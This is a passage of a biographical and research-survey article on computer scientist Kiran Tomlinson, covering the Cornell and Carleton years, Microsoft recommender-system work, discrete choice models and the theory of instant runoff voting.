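# Kiran Tomlinson: from computer science at Cornell to research on AI and work at Microsoft

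## Education and the move to Microsoft Research

Kiran Tomlinson is a computer scientist at Microsoft Research who has built mathematical models of how people choose and vote and now studies how they use AI. Tomlinson's best-known paper is probably *Working with AI* (2025), written with Jaffe and other colleagues. The team sorted 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot by the work activities they involved, and estimated how much successful use of the chatbot overlaps with the work of each occupation. Earlier papers deal with discrete choice models, which give the probability that a person picks each option from a finite set, and with instant runoff voting, where voters rank the candidates and the one with the fewest first-place votes is eliminated each round until one remains. Every Tomlinson paper listed in DBLP, a computer science bibliography, has at least one coauthor.

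### Carleton College

Tomlinson double-majored in mathematics and computer science at Carleton College in Northfield, Minnesota, in the class of 2019. In April 2018 the Goldwater Foundation, which awards scholarships to US undergraduates in science, mathematics and engineering, gave Tomlinson an honorable mention. The foundation chose 211 scholars from 1,280 nominees that year and gave honorable mentions to another 281.

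Research had already started by then. According to Carleton College's *Greenfield ’19, Tomlinson ’19 Receive Recognition from Goldwater Foundation* (2018), Tomlinson was studying how information spreads through social networks with David Liben-Nowell, a computer scientist at Carleton, and Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist at Cornell University. Tomlinson was also assisting Layla Oesper, another Carleton computer scientist, with computational research on cancer genomics. So Kleinberg, the later doctoral adviser, was a collaborator at least a year before Tomlinson got to Cornell. (The same notice mentions a hope of contributing to space exploration, which has left no trace in the publications.)

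The Carleton collaborations led to three papers. Tomlinson and Oesper's *Examining Tumor Phylogeny Inference in Noisy Sequencing Data* (2018) is about how well one can reconstruct the family tree of a tumor's cells, which acquire mutations as they divide, when sequencing measures those mutations inaccurately. *Distance Measures for Tumor Evolutionary Trees* (2020), with Zach DiNardo, Anna Ritz and Oesper, is about how to measure the difference between two such trees, for instance when two methods produce different trees for the same tumor. In *Summarizing Diverging String Sequences, with Applications to Chain-Letter Petitions* (2020), Patty Commins, Liben-Nowell, Tina Liu and Tomlinson studied how to combine diverging copies of a petition into one summary. People sign, copy and forward these petitions, so the lists of names branch and pick up errors.

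Tomlinson's work on cancer and chain letters dealt with nearly the same computational problem. In both, something gets copied with mistakes, the copies split into separate lines of descent, and the researcher has to work backward from only some of the late, damaged copies. These papers don't deal with choice or voting, which Tomlinson took up in graduate school.

### Cornell

Tomlinson began doctoral work at Cornell in 2019, according to the CV of Austin Benson, then an assistant professor of computer science there. The CV lists Tomlinson among Benson's PhD students for 2019 to 2021. Benson had been publishing on discrete choice since 2016, which very likely explains how a student who had worked on tumor trees came to the topic. Their first joint paper appeared as a preprint in February 2020, within months of Tomlinson's start, and two more papers on discrete choice followed at a data mining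 conference in 2021.

Benson advised Tomlinson for roughly the first two years, then left Cornell in 2021 to become a quantitative analyst at the investment firm D. E. Shaw. Kleinberg, who had written several papers with Benson and had known Tomlinson since Carleton, was the adviser when Tomlinson finished the degree. Tomlinson's own account on the Microsoft Research profile page *Kiran Tomlinson* therefore names only Kleinberg as adviser, as does *Tomlinson Kiran*, an entry in the Mathematics Genealogy Project's database of doctorates and advisers.

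Tomlinson's research moved from choice to voting at about the same time. In July 2022 Tomlinson, Johan Ugander and Kleinberg posted their first paper on voting, and the three went on to write most of the voting papers. The two collaborations overlapped, however. Ugander had already written one of the 2021 choice papers with Tomlinson and Benson, and Tomlinson and Benson posted another choice paper in May 2022, after Benson had gone into finance. Tomlinson received the PhD in 2024 for a dissertation called *Computational Perspectives on Individual and Collective Decision-Making*, whose title covers both the choice papers (individual decisions) and the voting papers (collective decisions).

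Midway through the PhD, Tomlinson returned to Carleton as a visiting instructor for the winter and spring terms of 2023 and taught two courses, Data Structures and Math of CS, according to Carleton College's *Welcome our two new visiting faculty to the CS Department!* (2023). Tomlinson continued doing research while teaching, and an early version of the paper on whether instant runoff voting favors moderate candidates went online that March. Tomlinson also kept working with Liben-Nowell, and in January 2024 the two posted a paper with three other coauthors on how people rank options.

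### Two internships on workplace software

Tomlinson also interned at Microsoft twice during the PhD. The Microsoft Research profile doesn't date the internships, but it lists their subjects as recommendations in networks and multi-organization recommendation. These match two 2023 papers on which Tomlinson is first author. Both papers are about recommender systems for workplace tools such as Microsoft Teams, where colleagues chat and post messages, and SharePoint, where they share files. A recommender system is software that selects which posts, files or people to show a user.

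In *Workplace Recommendation with Temporal Network Objectives*, Tomlinson, Neville and colleagues (2023) set out to design recommendations that are relevant and also help information travel between teams. An ordinary recommender is designed for relevance, meaning that it suggests things people will want to open. A company might want more, because a system that mostly suggests what a person's own team has written gives everyone relevant material but moves very little of it between teams.

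Researchers had already built recommenders that try to improve a network as a whole, but they had used static graphs, which show whether two people are linked but not when they communicate. Information flow depends on the order of messages. Suppose a designer writes to a salesperson on Monday, and an engineer writes to the designer on Tuesday. A static graph shows a path from the engineer through the designer to the salesperson, but the engineer's news could not have reached the salesperson through these messages, because the designer wrote to the salesperson before hearing from the engineer.

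This makes the problem harder in two ways. A measure of flow has to follow paths in chronological order and be fast enough to compute for a very large company. The recommender also has to work online, meaning that it makes each decision as events arrive, without knowing who will write to whom next week. Tomlinson and colleagues developed measures of temporal flow that can be computed at this scale, and then algorithms that pick recommendations for both relevance and cross-team flow.

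Their data covered one month of communication among 180,000 Microsoft employees: email, chats and posts on Teams, and file sharing on SharePoint. On these records, the algorithms significantly improved the flow of information between teams, with a small drop in the usual relevance measures. The evaluation was offline, so the team used a model to estimate how recommendations would have altered communication instead of testing them on employees. If real employees ignored suggestions from distant teams more often than the model assumes, the gain would shrink. The result is good evidence that information flow can be improved with little loss of relevance, but it is weaker evidence about how large the benefit would be in a working office, and it comes from a single company.

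The other internship paper is about training recommenders for products like Teams, which serve many companies at once. Developers have to decide whose data to train on, and there are two standard approaches. Global training pools every organization's data, which gives the model the most information but also includes every organization's quirks and errors. Training a separate model for each organization avoids noise from the others but limits each model to that organization's data, and a new customer has hardly any.

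In *Targeted Training for Multi-organization Recommendation*, Tomlinson, Wan and colleagues ran experiments with real data and found that neither approach suits the problem well, because organizations differ in how far their patterns of interaction carry over to others. They proposed targeted training, which automatically selects the organizations whose data are cleanest and most representative of the general trend, and develops the model on those. Another organization's records add information, but if that organization behaves unusually or its records are messy, they can make the model less accurate for other organizations. The team used theoretical analysis and simulation to work out when leaving data out works better than pooling everything.

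They then tested the method on large datasets from Teams, SharePoint, Reddit, the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, and DBLP. They measured its performance by mean average precision, a standard score for ranked lists. For each relevant item in a list, they calculated the share of items up to and including it that were relevant. The average of those shares is the list's score, and the mean over many lists is the final score. If a user wants two items and the system ranks them first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, so the list scores 0.75. It would score 1 if the system ranked them first and second.

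In many of the cases Tomlinson and colleagues tried, targeted training raised this score across organizations by 10 to 15% over global training. If that is a relative gain, a score of 0.40 would become 0.44 to 0.46. Targeted training was also more robust to poor data from some organizations, and it did better on organizations that were not included in the training. The last result probably matters most to a company selling software, since every new customer is an organization the model was not trained on. The framework works with many kinds of model, from simple regression to graph neural networks, as long as the model can make recommendations for users who were not in its training data.

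An average gain across organizations does not guarantee better recommendations for employees of an organization that works in an unusual way, because the selection tends to leave out data from such organizations.

### From workplace software to the study of work

Tomlinson joined Microsoft Research as a full-time researcher some time after April 2024. On 4 April 2024, AIhub published *The moderating effect of instant runoff voting*, an article Tomlinson wrote about the voting research for a general audience, which still described Tomlinson as a PhD candidate at Cornell. Tomlinson had evidently made the move by July 2025, when the first version of *Working with AI* appeared. Tomlinson is now a Senior Researcher in the AI Interaction and Learning group, studying how large language models affect labor and what kinds of problems they can solve.

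The profile gives the sequence of events but no reason for Tomlinson's move from a dissertation on choice and voting to the study of work. Any link between the internships and the later research is therefore an inference from coauthors and subjects.

Tomlinson's internship research fits reasonably well with his later work. Both internship papers treat the digital traces of office life as data about how people behave, and *Working with AI* does the same with chatbot conversations. Two of his coauthors on the targeted training paper, Jaime Teevan and Brent Hecht, also edit Microsoft's New Future of Work reports, which review research on how work is changing. Jennifer Neville, a coauthor on the information flow paper, worked with him again after the move, on a 2025 paper with Tobias Schnabel and Adith Swaminathan about why language models fail at some kinds of reasoning.

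But the connection through Neville leads to the research on reasoning, not the research on labor. None of Tomlinson's four co-authors on *Working with AI* (Sonia Jaffe, Will Wang, Scott Counts and Siddharth Suri) co-wrote either internship paper. The internship papers are about which item a system should show to which employee, not about which tasks make up a job or which of them a machine could help with. The internships therefore account fairly well for how Tomlinson came to Microsoft and got used to working with its data, but only partly for the interest in occupations, which may just as well have come from the new colleagues or from the arrival of chatbots used by millions of people.

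Tomlinson's own profile describes the research background before Microsoft as modeling individual and collective human decision-making, and mentions the internships only in a single, separate sentence. Tomlinson continued the earlier research after moving to Microsoft. In February 2025, five months before *Working with AI* came out, Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg posted another paper on instant runoff voting.

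## Research on how individuals choose

Tomlinson wrote most of the papers on individual choice with Benson, the first doctoral adviser, and they build on the multinomial logit, the standard discrete choice model. In this model each option *i* has a utility *u<sub>i</sub>*, a number for how much the person values it. Someone with the choice set *C* (the options available at that moment) picks option *i* with probability

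$$\Pr(i \mid C) = \frac{\exp(u_i)}{\sum_{j \in C} \exp(u_j)}$$

The exponential turns each utility into a positive weight, and an option's probability is its share of the total weight. Economists usually justify the formula by assuming that people pick the option with the highest utility but perceive each utility with some random error. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, the formula follows exactly.

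Suppose a bus has a weight of 1 and a car a weight of 2. Commuters then take the bus 1/3 of the time and the car 2/3. If the bus company adds a second, identical bus, the weights become 1, 1 and 2, and the model predicts shares of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The car would lose a quarter of its users, even though the second bus offers nothing new. Real bus riders would mostly split between the two buses, leaving the car's share near 2/3.

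The odd prediction comes from the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the assumption that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is offered. Under IIA, the odds of car to first bus are 2 to 1 with or without the second bus. The assumption is convenient because researchers need only one number per option to predict choices from a new set of options, but people repeatedly violate it in experiments. Psychologists and economists call these violations context effects. The buses illustrate the similarity effect, in which similar options split a person's preferences. In the compromise effect, people favor a middle option, such as the middle-priced wine. In the attraction effect, an inferior version of a product makes the better version more appealing.

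### Choosing which options to add

If the available options affect what people choose, then whoever controls the options has some influence over a group. In *Choice Set Optimization Under Discrete Choice Models of Group Decisions*, Tomlinson and Benson (2020) asked how hard it is to use that influence well. In their setup, a group has some core options, and a planner can add any of a list of extras. The planner might want the group to agree more about the core options, agree less, or favor a particular one. They measure disagreement by adding up the differences between each pair of people's probabilities of choosing each core option. To measure how well the planner has promoted an option, they count the people who prefer it to every other core option.

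Agreement and disagreement are both hard to optimize, even under the plain multinomial logit. For example, a single core option might have a weight of 200 for one person and 50 for another, while both value the extra options equally. With no extras, both people are certain to choose the core option, so the gap between their probabilities of choosing it is zero. With extras weighing 100 in total, the probabilities are 200/300 and 50/150, a gap of 1/3. With extras weighing 400, they are 200/600 and 50/450, a gap of 2/9. The gap is largest when the extras weigh exactly 100, so a planner who could always maximize disagreement could also tell whether some of the numbers on a list add up to exactly 100, by using them as the extras' weights. This is the subset sum problem, which is NP-hard, so a fast method for every case of it would also solve a large family of problems with no known fast method.

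Promotion is impossible under the multinomial logit because, by IIA, no extra can change which core option a person likes best. Models with context effects make it possible, but Tomlinson and Benson proved that it is NP-hard in general. Some restrictions make it easy. In the nested logit, for example, people first choose a category (say fish or steak) and then a dish within it. If everyone sorts the options into the same categories, the planner can check each extra and leave out those that would draw people away from the target more than from its rivals. Agreement and disagreement stay NP-hard under the same restriction.

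They designed an approximation algorithm for the hard problems. Many combinations of extras have almost the same total weight for everyone in the group, so the algorithm keeps only one from each such cluster. Its running time is manageable for a few people or subgroups but grows exponentially with their number.

They tested the new algorithm on 5,029 commuting choices from a San Francisco survey, 97,009 insurance policy purchases and 90,493 online shopping purchases, splitting each population in two. They compared it with a greedy method, which repeatedly adds the single option that helps most. On the insurance data, they tried to promote the less popular option of each pair. This was possible in 252 cases. The greedy method failed in 37% of them, while the new algorithm found a solution every time except at its coarsest settings.

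In the commuting data, adding biking and walking as options worked best for making city and suburban residents agree about driving alone and taking transit, because both groups would then do less of each. The measure counts abandoning the original options together as agreement, which is probably not what someone brokering a compromise wants.

### How features change what people value

One of the models in that paper represents context effects with a separate number for each pair of options, for how much the presence of one raises or lowers the utility of the other. A model like this has nothing to say about an option that was missing from the data. Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, a preprint that they published at a conference the next year, therefore modeled effects between features, such as price or star rating. Their linear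 context logit gives option *i* the utility

$$u_i(C) = (\theta + A x_C)^{\top} x_i$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* lists the features of the option, *x<sub>C</sub>* is the average of those features over the choice set, and θ holds the person's basic weight on each feature. Each entry of the new matrix *A* gives the effect of one feature's average on the weight of another. If all the entries are zero, the model is an ordinary logit.

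Their example is a diner who normally puts a weight of 1 on both fast service and the wine list. When choosing between two cheap restaurants, the diner puts a weight of 2 on speed and 0 on wine. Between two expensive ones, these weights are reversed. Two entries of *A* capture these changes. As the average price rises, one lowers the weight on speed and the other raises the weight on wine.

Tomlinson and Benson fitted the model to surveys, hotel bookings and 13 social networks. In the networks, a choice is a person forming a link to one of a contact's contacts. Context effects were statistically significant in all 13. To test whether accounting for these effects improved prediction, they used mean relative rank, which is the average position of the actual choice when the options are sorted from most to least probable, on a scale from 0 (top) to 1 (bottom). Compared with the ordinary logit,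 the new model lowered this score by 24% in a network of trust ratings among Bitcoin traders, from 0.189 to 0.144, and by 6% in a network of Facebook wall posts. In three networks of text messages the differences were not significant, and in one of those the score was slightly worse.

The clearest single finding comes from a survey in which 5,000 people each ranked 10 kinds of sushi, drawn at random from 100. People with more oily sushi on their list were more averse to oiliness. Because the lists were random, this could well be a causal effect.

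The hotel data, from 276,593 Expedia bookings, are harder to interpret. People minded high prices less when more of the hotels in their search results were on promotion. Perhaps the promotions made them feel better about spending. But Expedia's results already reflect what a user wants, so people's preferences could equally have affected which hotels they saw.

In a survey about cars, people seemed to like trucks more when their choice set had more trucks in it, and the same held for vans and station wagons. The effects were so strong that Tomlinson and Benson looked for the original description of the survey. They found that the researchers who ran it had built each choice set around the vehicle that the household said it planned to buy next. An influential earlier paper using the data had not mentioned this.

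### Choice set confounding

In *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021) gave the problem its name and worked out when it matters. It arises only when people differ in their preferences and the options they get depend on those preferences.

In a hypothetical example, two groups of commuters obey IIA, so each group's odds of choosing a car over a bus stay the same whether or not a bike is available. Group A can take a car or a bus, and 75% drive. Group B can also bike, and 20% drive, 60% take the bus and 20% bike. An analyst who pools the data without knowing the groups sees car-to-bus odds of 3 to 1 without a bike and 1 to 3 with one, and could wrongly conclude that the bike makes people prefer the bus. The odds differ because the groups have different preferences and were given different options. The no-bike data also overstate how many commuters would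 drive if everyone had only a car and a bus. If the groups are the same size, half would drive, not 75%.

Tomlinson and colleagues proved that a population of people who all obey the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) can produce any pattern of choice probabilities. Their short proof assigns a separate type of person to each possible choice set and lets each type see only that set. An analyst therefore can't determine whether context effects are real from choices and choice sets alone, and also needs some information about the people or how they got their options.

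The San Francisco commuting survey appears to be a real case of confounding. Among 1,661 commuters without a bike option, 72% drove alone. Among 829 who had the same options plus a bike, 83% did. Researchers had long used this survey to test models of context effects. When Tomlinson and colleagues ignored the commuters' characteristics, adding context effects improved the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by 85 (p < 10⁻¹⁰). When they controlled for those characteristics, the improvement fell to 20 and was no longer significant (p = 0.08). This doesn't rule out context effects, but confounding is the likelier explanation because the people who prepared the data had assigned the choice sets by rule, for instance listing driving only for those with a license and a car in the household. The result also weakens the 2020 paper's advice about biking and walking, which came from a context-effect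 model fitted to the same survey.

The paper adapts two standard corrections from causal inference, the study of how to infer causes from data. Both require covariates, which are recorded facts about each person.

- **Inverse probability weighting** counts each observation in inverse proportion to the chance that such a person would get that choice set. If a tenth of group A had a bike option, each of those people would count ten times, which restores group A to its proper share of the bike data. The method requires that the covariates account for any link between the person and the choice set ("choice set ignorability"), and that every kind of person has some chance of getting every choice set in the data ("positivity"). In the example above positivity fails, because nobody in group A had a bike option and so there is nobody to count more heavily. The analyst also has to estimate the chances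 correctly.
- **Regression** puts the covariates into the utility formula. An analyst who knew the groups could fit separate utilities for each and recover both sets of car-to-bus odds. This gives individual preferences as well as population averages, but it requires that the covariates capture everything relevant about people's preferences ("preference ignorability") and that the formula has the right form.

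An analyst can also combine them and get the benefit of whichever set of assumptions holds, at the price of noisier estimates.

For Expedia, weighting is the more plausible choice. The number of children in a party is probably a fairly good predictor of which hotels the site displays, and a much weaker predictor of which one the parents would like. After weighting, the estimated effect of price on preferences was much smaller. That would make sense if the site shows people hotels that already suit them and they then choose the cheapest. The apparent effects of context on price sensitivity also shrank but did not disappear. The team had no bookings from randomly assembled search results to check these estimates against. But in simulated data, where the team knew the true preferences, weighting improved the logit's predictions for random choice sets.

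For data without covariates, Tomlinson and colleagues used the choice sets as a clue to people's preferences, since someone whose options are all romance films probably likes romance. They clustered online shoppers by the products they had viewed and fitted a separate logit to each cluster. This described purchases much better than random clusters did, and better than a model that inferred hidden groups from purchases alone. The method works only for shoppers already in the data, and only if the options people see reflect their tastes.

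### Using social networks

Friends are another source of information about a person's preferences. In *Graph-based methods for discrete choice*, Tomlinson and Benson (2024) tried several ways of adding a social network to a choice model. The most successful was Laplacian regularization. Each person gets their own utility for each option, and the fitting procedure adds a penalty for every pair of linked people, proportional to the squared difference between their utilities. If two friends have utilities of 1 and 3 for an app, the squared difference is 4; if they have utilities of 1.9 and 2.1, it is 0.04. The penalty moves friends' estimates closer together unless their choices strongly suggest different preferences, and a person with no recorded choices gets estimates from the people they are linked to.

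The pair used data from a 2010 and 2011 study that logged the phones of people in a residential community, and linked each participant to the ten others whose phones were most often nearby. They also used the 2016 US presidential election, treating 3,112 counties as the choosers and linking counties with many Facebook friendships between them. A choice model suits elections well because ballots differ between states, which listed from 3 to 22 options.

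Laplacian regularization improved mean relative rank by up to 6.8% for app installations and up to 2.6% for the election, compared with logits that ignored the network. A graph neural network, which is more flexible but needs more computation, did no better than the ordinary logit on these data. None of the network methods helped for app use. How recently the person had last opened the app predicted use.

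Tomlinson and Benson concluded that social factors influence which apps people install but not which ones they use, which depends mainly on habit. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the baseline for use already included a strong predictor, while the baseline for installation had no information about the apps or the people. People can also use only the apps they have installed, so any social influence on installation affects which apps they can use. The installation result is a correlation, and the data cannot distinguish friends copying each other (contagion) from people with similar tastes becoming friends (homophily).

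The fitted model reflected social structure. Facebook was among the ten highest-utility apps for 70 of the 139 participants and Myspace for 27, and only 3 people were in both groups. Links within each group were more than twice as common as links between the two groups.

The pair also used the election model to predict the result if every ballot had listed only Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Each state's predicted winner was the same as with the real ballots, which does not support the popular theory that Clinton lost because of third-party candidates. This evidence is weak, however, because the model gave Trump four states that Clinton won (Maine, Minnesota, Nevada and New Hampshire). When the pair added "None of these candidates" to every ballot, the model also predicted that this option would win Rhode Island. Only Nevada had offered that option, so the model was extrapolating from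 voters in one unusual state to the whole country.

### Options people never considered

All these models take the choice set as known, but someone asked to name their three favorite films doesn't consider every film ever made. In *When the Universe is Too Big* (2024), Aoki-Sherwood, Bregou and colleagues, including Liben-Nowell and Tomlinson, studied rankings in which each option first has to come to mind. They did part of the work at Carleton. In their model, each option has its own probability of being considered, and the person ranks the considered options by repeated logit choices, picking first place, then second, and so on.

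They proved that no amount of ranking data can determine the consideration probabilities exactly, even if the utilities are known, but the data can still give bounds. If people value option *i* more than option *j* but *j* appears near the top more often, then people must consider *j* more often. In that case, if *i* appears near the top half as often as *j*, the odds of considering *i* are at most half the odds of considering *j*. So if people consider *j* half the time (odds of 1 to 1), they consider *i* at most a third of the time (1 to 2).

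The team applied this to a psychology experiment in which about 2,900 Americans judged how much each state had contributed to US history. In one task, participants rated ten random states, which shows how much they value a state when it is shown to them. In another, they named the top three from memory. If states have the same utilities in both tasks and people consider at least 15 states on average, Massachusetts and Virginia come to mind at least 59% of the time, and Missouri at most 11%.

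## Research on voting systems

Tomlinson's voting papers are mostly about two ways of electing one person. Under plurality voting, each voter names one candidate, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Under instant runoff voting (IRV), voters rank the candidates. IRV repeatedly eliminates the candidate in last place and transfers each of that candidate's votes to the next remaining choice on the ballot. Maine, Alaska and New York City use IRV for some elections. Supporters often say that IRV helps moderates, while some critics say it hurts them.

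In *The Moderating Effect of Instant Runoff Voting*, Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg (2024) asked whether the counting rule itself favors moderates, apart from any change in how candidates campaign. They used a standard one-dimensional model in which voters and candidates have positions on a line from 0 (far left) to 1 (far right), and each voter ranks the candidates from nearest to farthest. If voters are spread evenly, a candidate's share of the vote is the length of the part of the line that is closer to that candidate than to any other.

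For example, suppose four candidates stand at 0.15, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.90:

| Round | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 20% | 22.5% | 27.5% |
| Second | 35% | out | 37.5% | 27.5% |
| Third | 35% | out | 65% | out |

The two central candidates split the votes in the middle of the electorate, so plurality elects the candidate at 0.15. IRV first eliminates the candidate at 0.45, and three-quarters of those votes go to the candidate at 0.55. It then eliminates the candidate at 0.90, and all of those votes go to the candidate at 0.55, who wins.

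### The moderation theorem

Tomlinson and colleagues proved a similar result for any set of candidates. If voters are spread evenly along the line and at least one candidate stands between 1/6 and 5/6, the IRV winner comes from that middle two-thirds. They call such a range an exclusion zone because a candidate inside it prevents anyone outside it from winning.

Instant-runoff voting (IRV) removes candidates one at a time, so at some point only one moderate (a candidate inside the zone) is left. Suppose there are still extreme candidates on both sides. The moderate's share of the vote is half the distance between the nearest rival on the left and the nearest on the right. Those rivals stand below 1/6 and above 5/6, so they are more than 2/3 apart and the moderate has more than 1/3 of the vote. At least three candidates remain, and they cannot all have more than 1/3, so someone else is eliminated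 next.

This repeats until there are extreme candidates on only one side, say the right. The moderate then gets every voter to the left of the midpoint between the moderate and the nearest rival. Since the moderate is at 1/6 or higher and the rival is above 5/6, the midpoint is above 1/2, so the moderate wins with a majority.

The theorem does not hold for any narrower range. With candidates at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the first-choice vote shares are 35%, 30% and 35%, so IRV eliminates the centrist, who would have beaten either rival alone by 65% to 35%. Election researchers call this a center squeeze. It is consistent with the theorem, which counts a candidate at 0.2 as a moderate even though 80% of voters are further right.

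Under plurality, the smallest exclusion zone is the whole line except its two endpoints. Any candidate not exactly at 0 or 1 can win if enough others run, because they can crowd together and split the rest of the vote. Tomlinson and colleagues also found that when candidates take random positions, the plurality winner becomes equally likely to come from anywhere on the line as the number of candidates grows. Under IRV, an extreme candidate can win only if nobody runs in the middle two-thirds, and with five random candidates the chance of that is 1 in 243.

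IRV can still elect a more extreme candidate than plurality does, but with symmetrically distributed voters this can happen only if there are at least five candidates. For example, if candidates stand at 0.01, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, plurality elects the centrist with 30% of the vote. IRV first eliminates the two candidates at the ends, whose votes raise the candidates at 0.2 and 0.8 to 35% each, and then eliminates the centrist.

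### Polarized voters

The argument also applies to symmetric distributions other than an even spread of voters, as long as the last moderate always keeps more than a third of the vote. If voters are concentrated toward the center, the zone can leave out the outermost sixth of voters on each side. If they are concentrated toward the ends, the zone is wider and excludes fewer candidates. It disappears when a third of voters are in the leftmost quarter of the line and another third are in the rightmost quarter.

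Beyond that point the effect reverses, and IRV cannot elect a sufficiently central candidate if there are candidates at both extremes. Suppose 40% of voters are spread evenly over the leftmost fifth of the line, 40% over the rightmost fifth, and 20% in between. A centrist at 0.5 who faces rivals at 0.1 and 0.9 gets about 13% of first choices and is eliminated in the first round.

In the AIhub article, Tomlinson argued that modern democracies are probably not this polarized, since more than a third of Americans call themselves moderate. An electorate this polarized would have fewer than a third of its voters in the middle half of the line. But people who call themselves moderate could still be outside the middle half.

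The assumptions about distance and a single dimension are harder to check. A conservative voter might rank every conservative above every liberal, even if a liberal's position is closer to the voter's own. The proof also assumes complete rankings and fixed candidate positions.

### Beyond one dimension

Voters may care about several issues that can't be reduced to a single scale. In *Exclusion Zones of Instant Runoff Voting*, Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg (2025) showed that the guarantee mostly fails in that case. If voters are spread evenly over a rectangle, or a box of any higher dimension, the only exclusion zone is the whole space, so no candidate is excluded.

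The proof uses a chain of elections. The center of a rectangle beats any other position head to head, so every exclusion zone must contain it. The team then found a set of candidates with which the center can lose. Since the center is in the zone, the winner of that election must be too. That winner can lose another election, and so on until a candidate in a corner wins. A corner loses head to head to every other position, so a zone that contains a corner must contain the whole rectangle.

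This does not show that IRV often elects extremists when there are two issues, only that the model no longer rules it out.

Some irregular spaces do have a zone. The team's example is a long, thin strip with a large triangle of voters at one end and a small triangle at the other. If voters measure distance by adding up their differences on the two issues, IRV never elects anyone from the far part of the small end when a candidate is running elsewhere. About 61% of the voters are in the large triangle, and they all end up supporting the last candidate left in the zone. But the zone includes the large triangle, so the result protects against only one of the two extremes.

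The team also replaced the line with a network, in which people vote for whichever candidate is the fewest links away, as students might in a class election. Checking whether a group of people forms an exclusion zone is computationally hard in general (co-NP-complete). A later paper, *A Tractability Boundary for Exclusion Zones in Instant-Runoff Voting* (2026), examines which kinds of network make the problem hard. Tomlinson and colleagues designed an approximate method and ran it on friendship networks from 56 New Jersey middle schools. In 33 of them, it found a group that probably acts as an exclusion zone at least 99% of the time. These groups contained 95% of the students on average, so they shut out only a few students, mostly on the fringes.

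### Does IRV favor moderates in practice?

The main competing finding comes from Atkinson, Foley and Ganz (2024), two legal scholars and a political economist. In *Beyond the Spoiler Effect*, they used a survey of more than 50,000 Americans to simulate elections in every state and found that IRV winners tend to be further from the state's median voter than winners under other ranked systems, especially in polarized states. They favor Condorcet methods, which elect any candidate who would beat each rival head to head. In a one-dimensional model with complete rankings, this winner is the candidate closest to the median voter.

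This does not contradict the theorem, which compares IRV with plurality. Tomlinson and colleagues pointed out that Condorcet methods have a stronger moderating effect in their model, and said they studied IRV and plurality because governments use them. But the theorem is no reason to pick IRV over another ranked system. Foley and Maskin (2025), in *Condorcet Voting*, prefer Condorcet methods partly because these methods are better at finding a compromise.

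The size of that advantage in a real election is less clear. In *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026) repeated the simulations with more realistic voters. In one version, voters left distant candidates off their ballots, with the cutoff set so that about a third of voters ranked only one candidate, as in real US elections. The gap between IRV and Condorcet methods then almost vanished in most states. When voters could also stay home or misjudge where candidates stood, the gap in four-candidate elections shrank by about three-quarters in Michigan but only a third in Alaska.

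Much of this convergence came from Condorcet winners becoming more extreme. A centrist beats each rival with the help of voters who rank the centrist second or third, and short ballots leave out those rankings. The result also depends on why voters stop ranking. More of the gap remained when McCune and colleagues shortened ballots at random.

Evidence from actual elections is more favorable to IRV. Volić (2025), in *New study finds a more effective way to hold US elections*, reported that plurality was 50% more likely to elect an extreme candidate in an analysis of about 2,000 ranked elections in the US, Australia and Scotland and 60 million simulated ones. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) concludes that IRV can elect a very weak candidate but rarely does, and that in spatial models this usually involves a center squeeze. In defense of IRV, *Shaky political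 “science” misses mark on ranked choice voting* calls a study by Condorcet supporters unrealistic because its simulated IRV elections chose the Condorcet winner only 60% of the time.

*Assessing Alaska's top-4 primary and ranked choice voting electoral reform* reports that after Alaska changed its electoral system, more extremists ran but winners were more likely to be centrists. Alaska introduced instant-runoff voting (IRV) together with an open primary that sends four candidates to the general election, so it is hard to tell how much of the change was due to IRV.

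Candidates may also change their platforms in response to the voting system, which the theorem does not account for. *Politics Transformed?* describes a model in which candidates can either mobilize core supporters or court undecided voters. In this model, ranked voting makes platforms more polarized when voters are disengaged, party loyalty is strong and one candidate has a larger base.

### Ballot length

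Many places that use instant runoff voting limit how many candidates a voter can rank. Minneapolis allows three, Alaska four and New York City five. With a limit of one, the system is the same as plurality voting. In their first voting paper, *Ballot Length in Instant Runoff Voting*, Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg (2022) studied how this limit affects the winner if voters' preferences stay the same.

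Suppose four voters rank A first, three rank B first, and two rank C first and B second. If voters can rank only one candidate, C is eliminated and A beats B by four votes to three. If they can rank two, C's two votes transfer to B, who wins by five to four.

The team proved that with *k* candidates, up to *k* − 1 of them can win at different ballot lengths. Almost any sequence of winners is possible, including one where candidate A wins at every odd length and candidate B at every even length. There is one restriction. For example, the candidate who wins when ballots have three slots must also survive the first three eliminations on longer ballots, because those eliminations depend only on voters' top three choices.

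Such extreme cases seem to be very rare. The team took the ballots from 168 real elections in PrefLib, a public collection of preference data, and cut them to every shorter length. Shorter ballots could have changed the outcome in a quarter of the elections, with two different winners in 41 elections and three in one. In the 2009 mayoral race in Burlington, Vermont, Bob Kiss won under IRV, but Kurt Wright would have won under plurality, and the race would have been nearly even with two slots on the ballot.

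The figure of a quarter includes cuts down to a single slot, and 87 of the elections took place inside anonymous organizations, so it does not estimate what would happen if a city went from five slots to three. Tomlinson and colleagues also assumed that voters with fewer slots would submit the same ranking, cut short, but real voters might save their last slot for a candidate with a better chance.

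Ballot length also affects how moderate the winner is. In the four-candidate example at the start, letting voters rank two candidates is enough to elect the one at 0.55, but if they can rank only one, the candidate at 0.15 wins.

### Candidates who copy winners

The moderation theorem does not explain how candidates come to hold their positions. In a classic model by Harold Hotelling and Anthony Downs, two candidates who only want to win both move to the median voter, because a candidate who stands elsewhere gets fewer votes. Yet countries with plurality voting often have two large parties that are far apart. In *Replicating Electoral Success*, Tomlinson, Namjoshi and colleagues (2024), including Ugander and Kleinberg, tried the simpler assumption that candidates copy whoever won last time.

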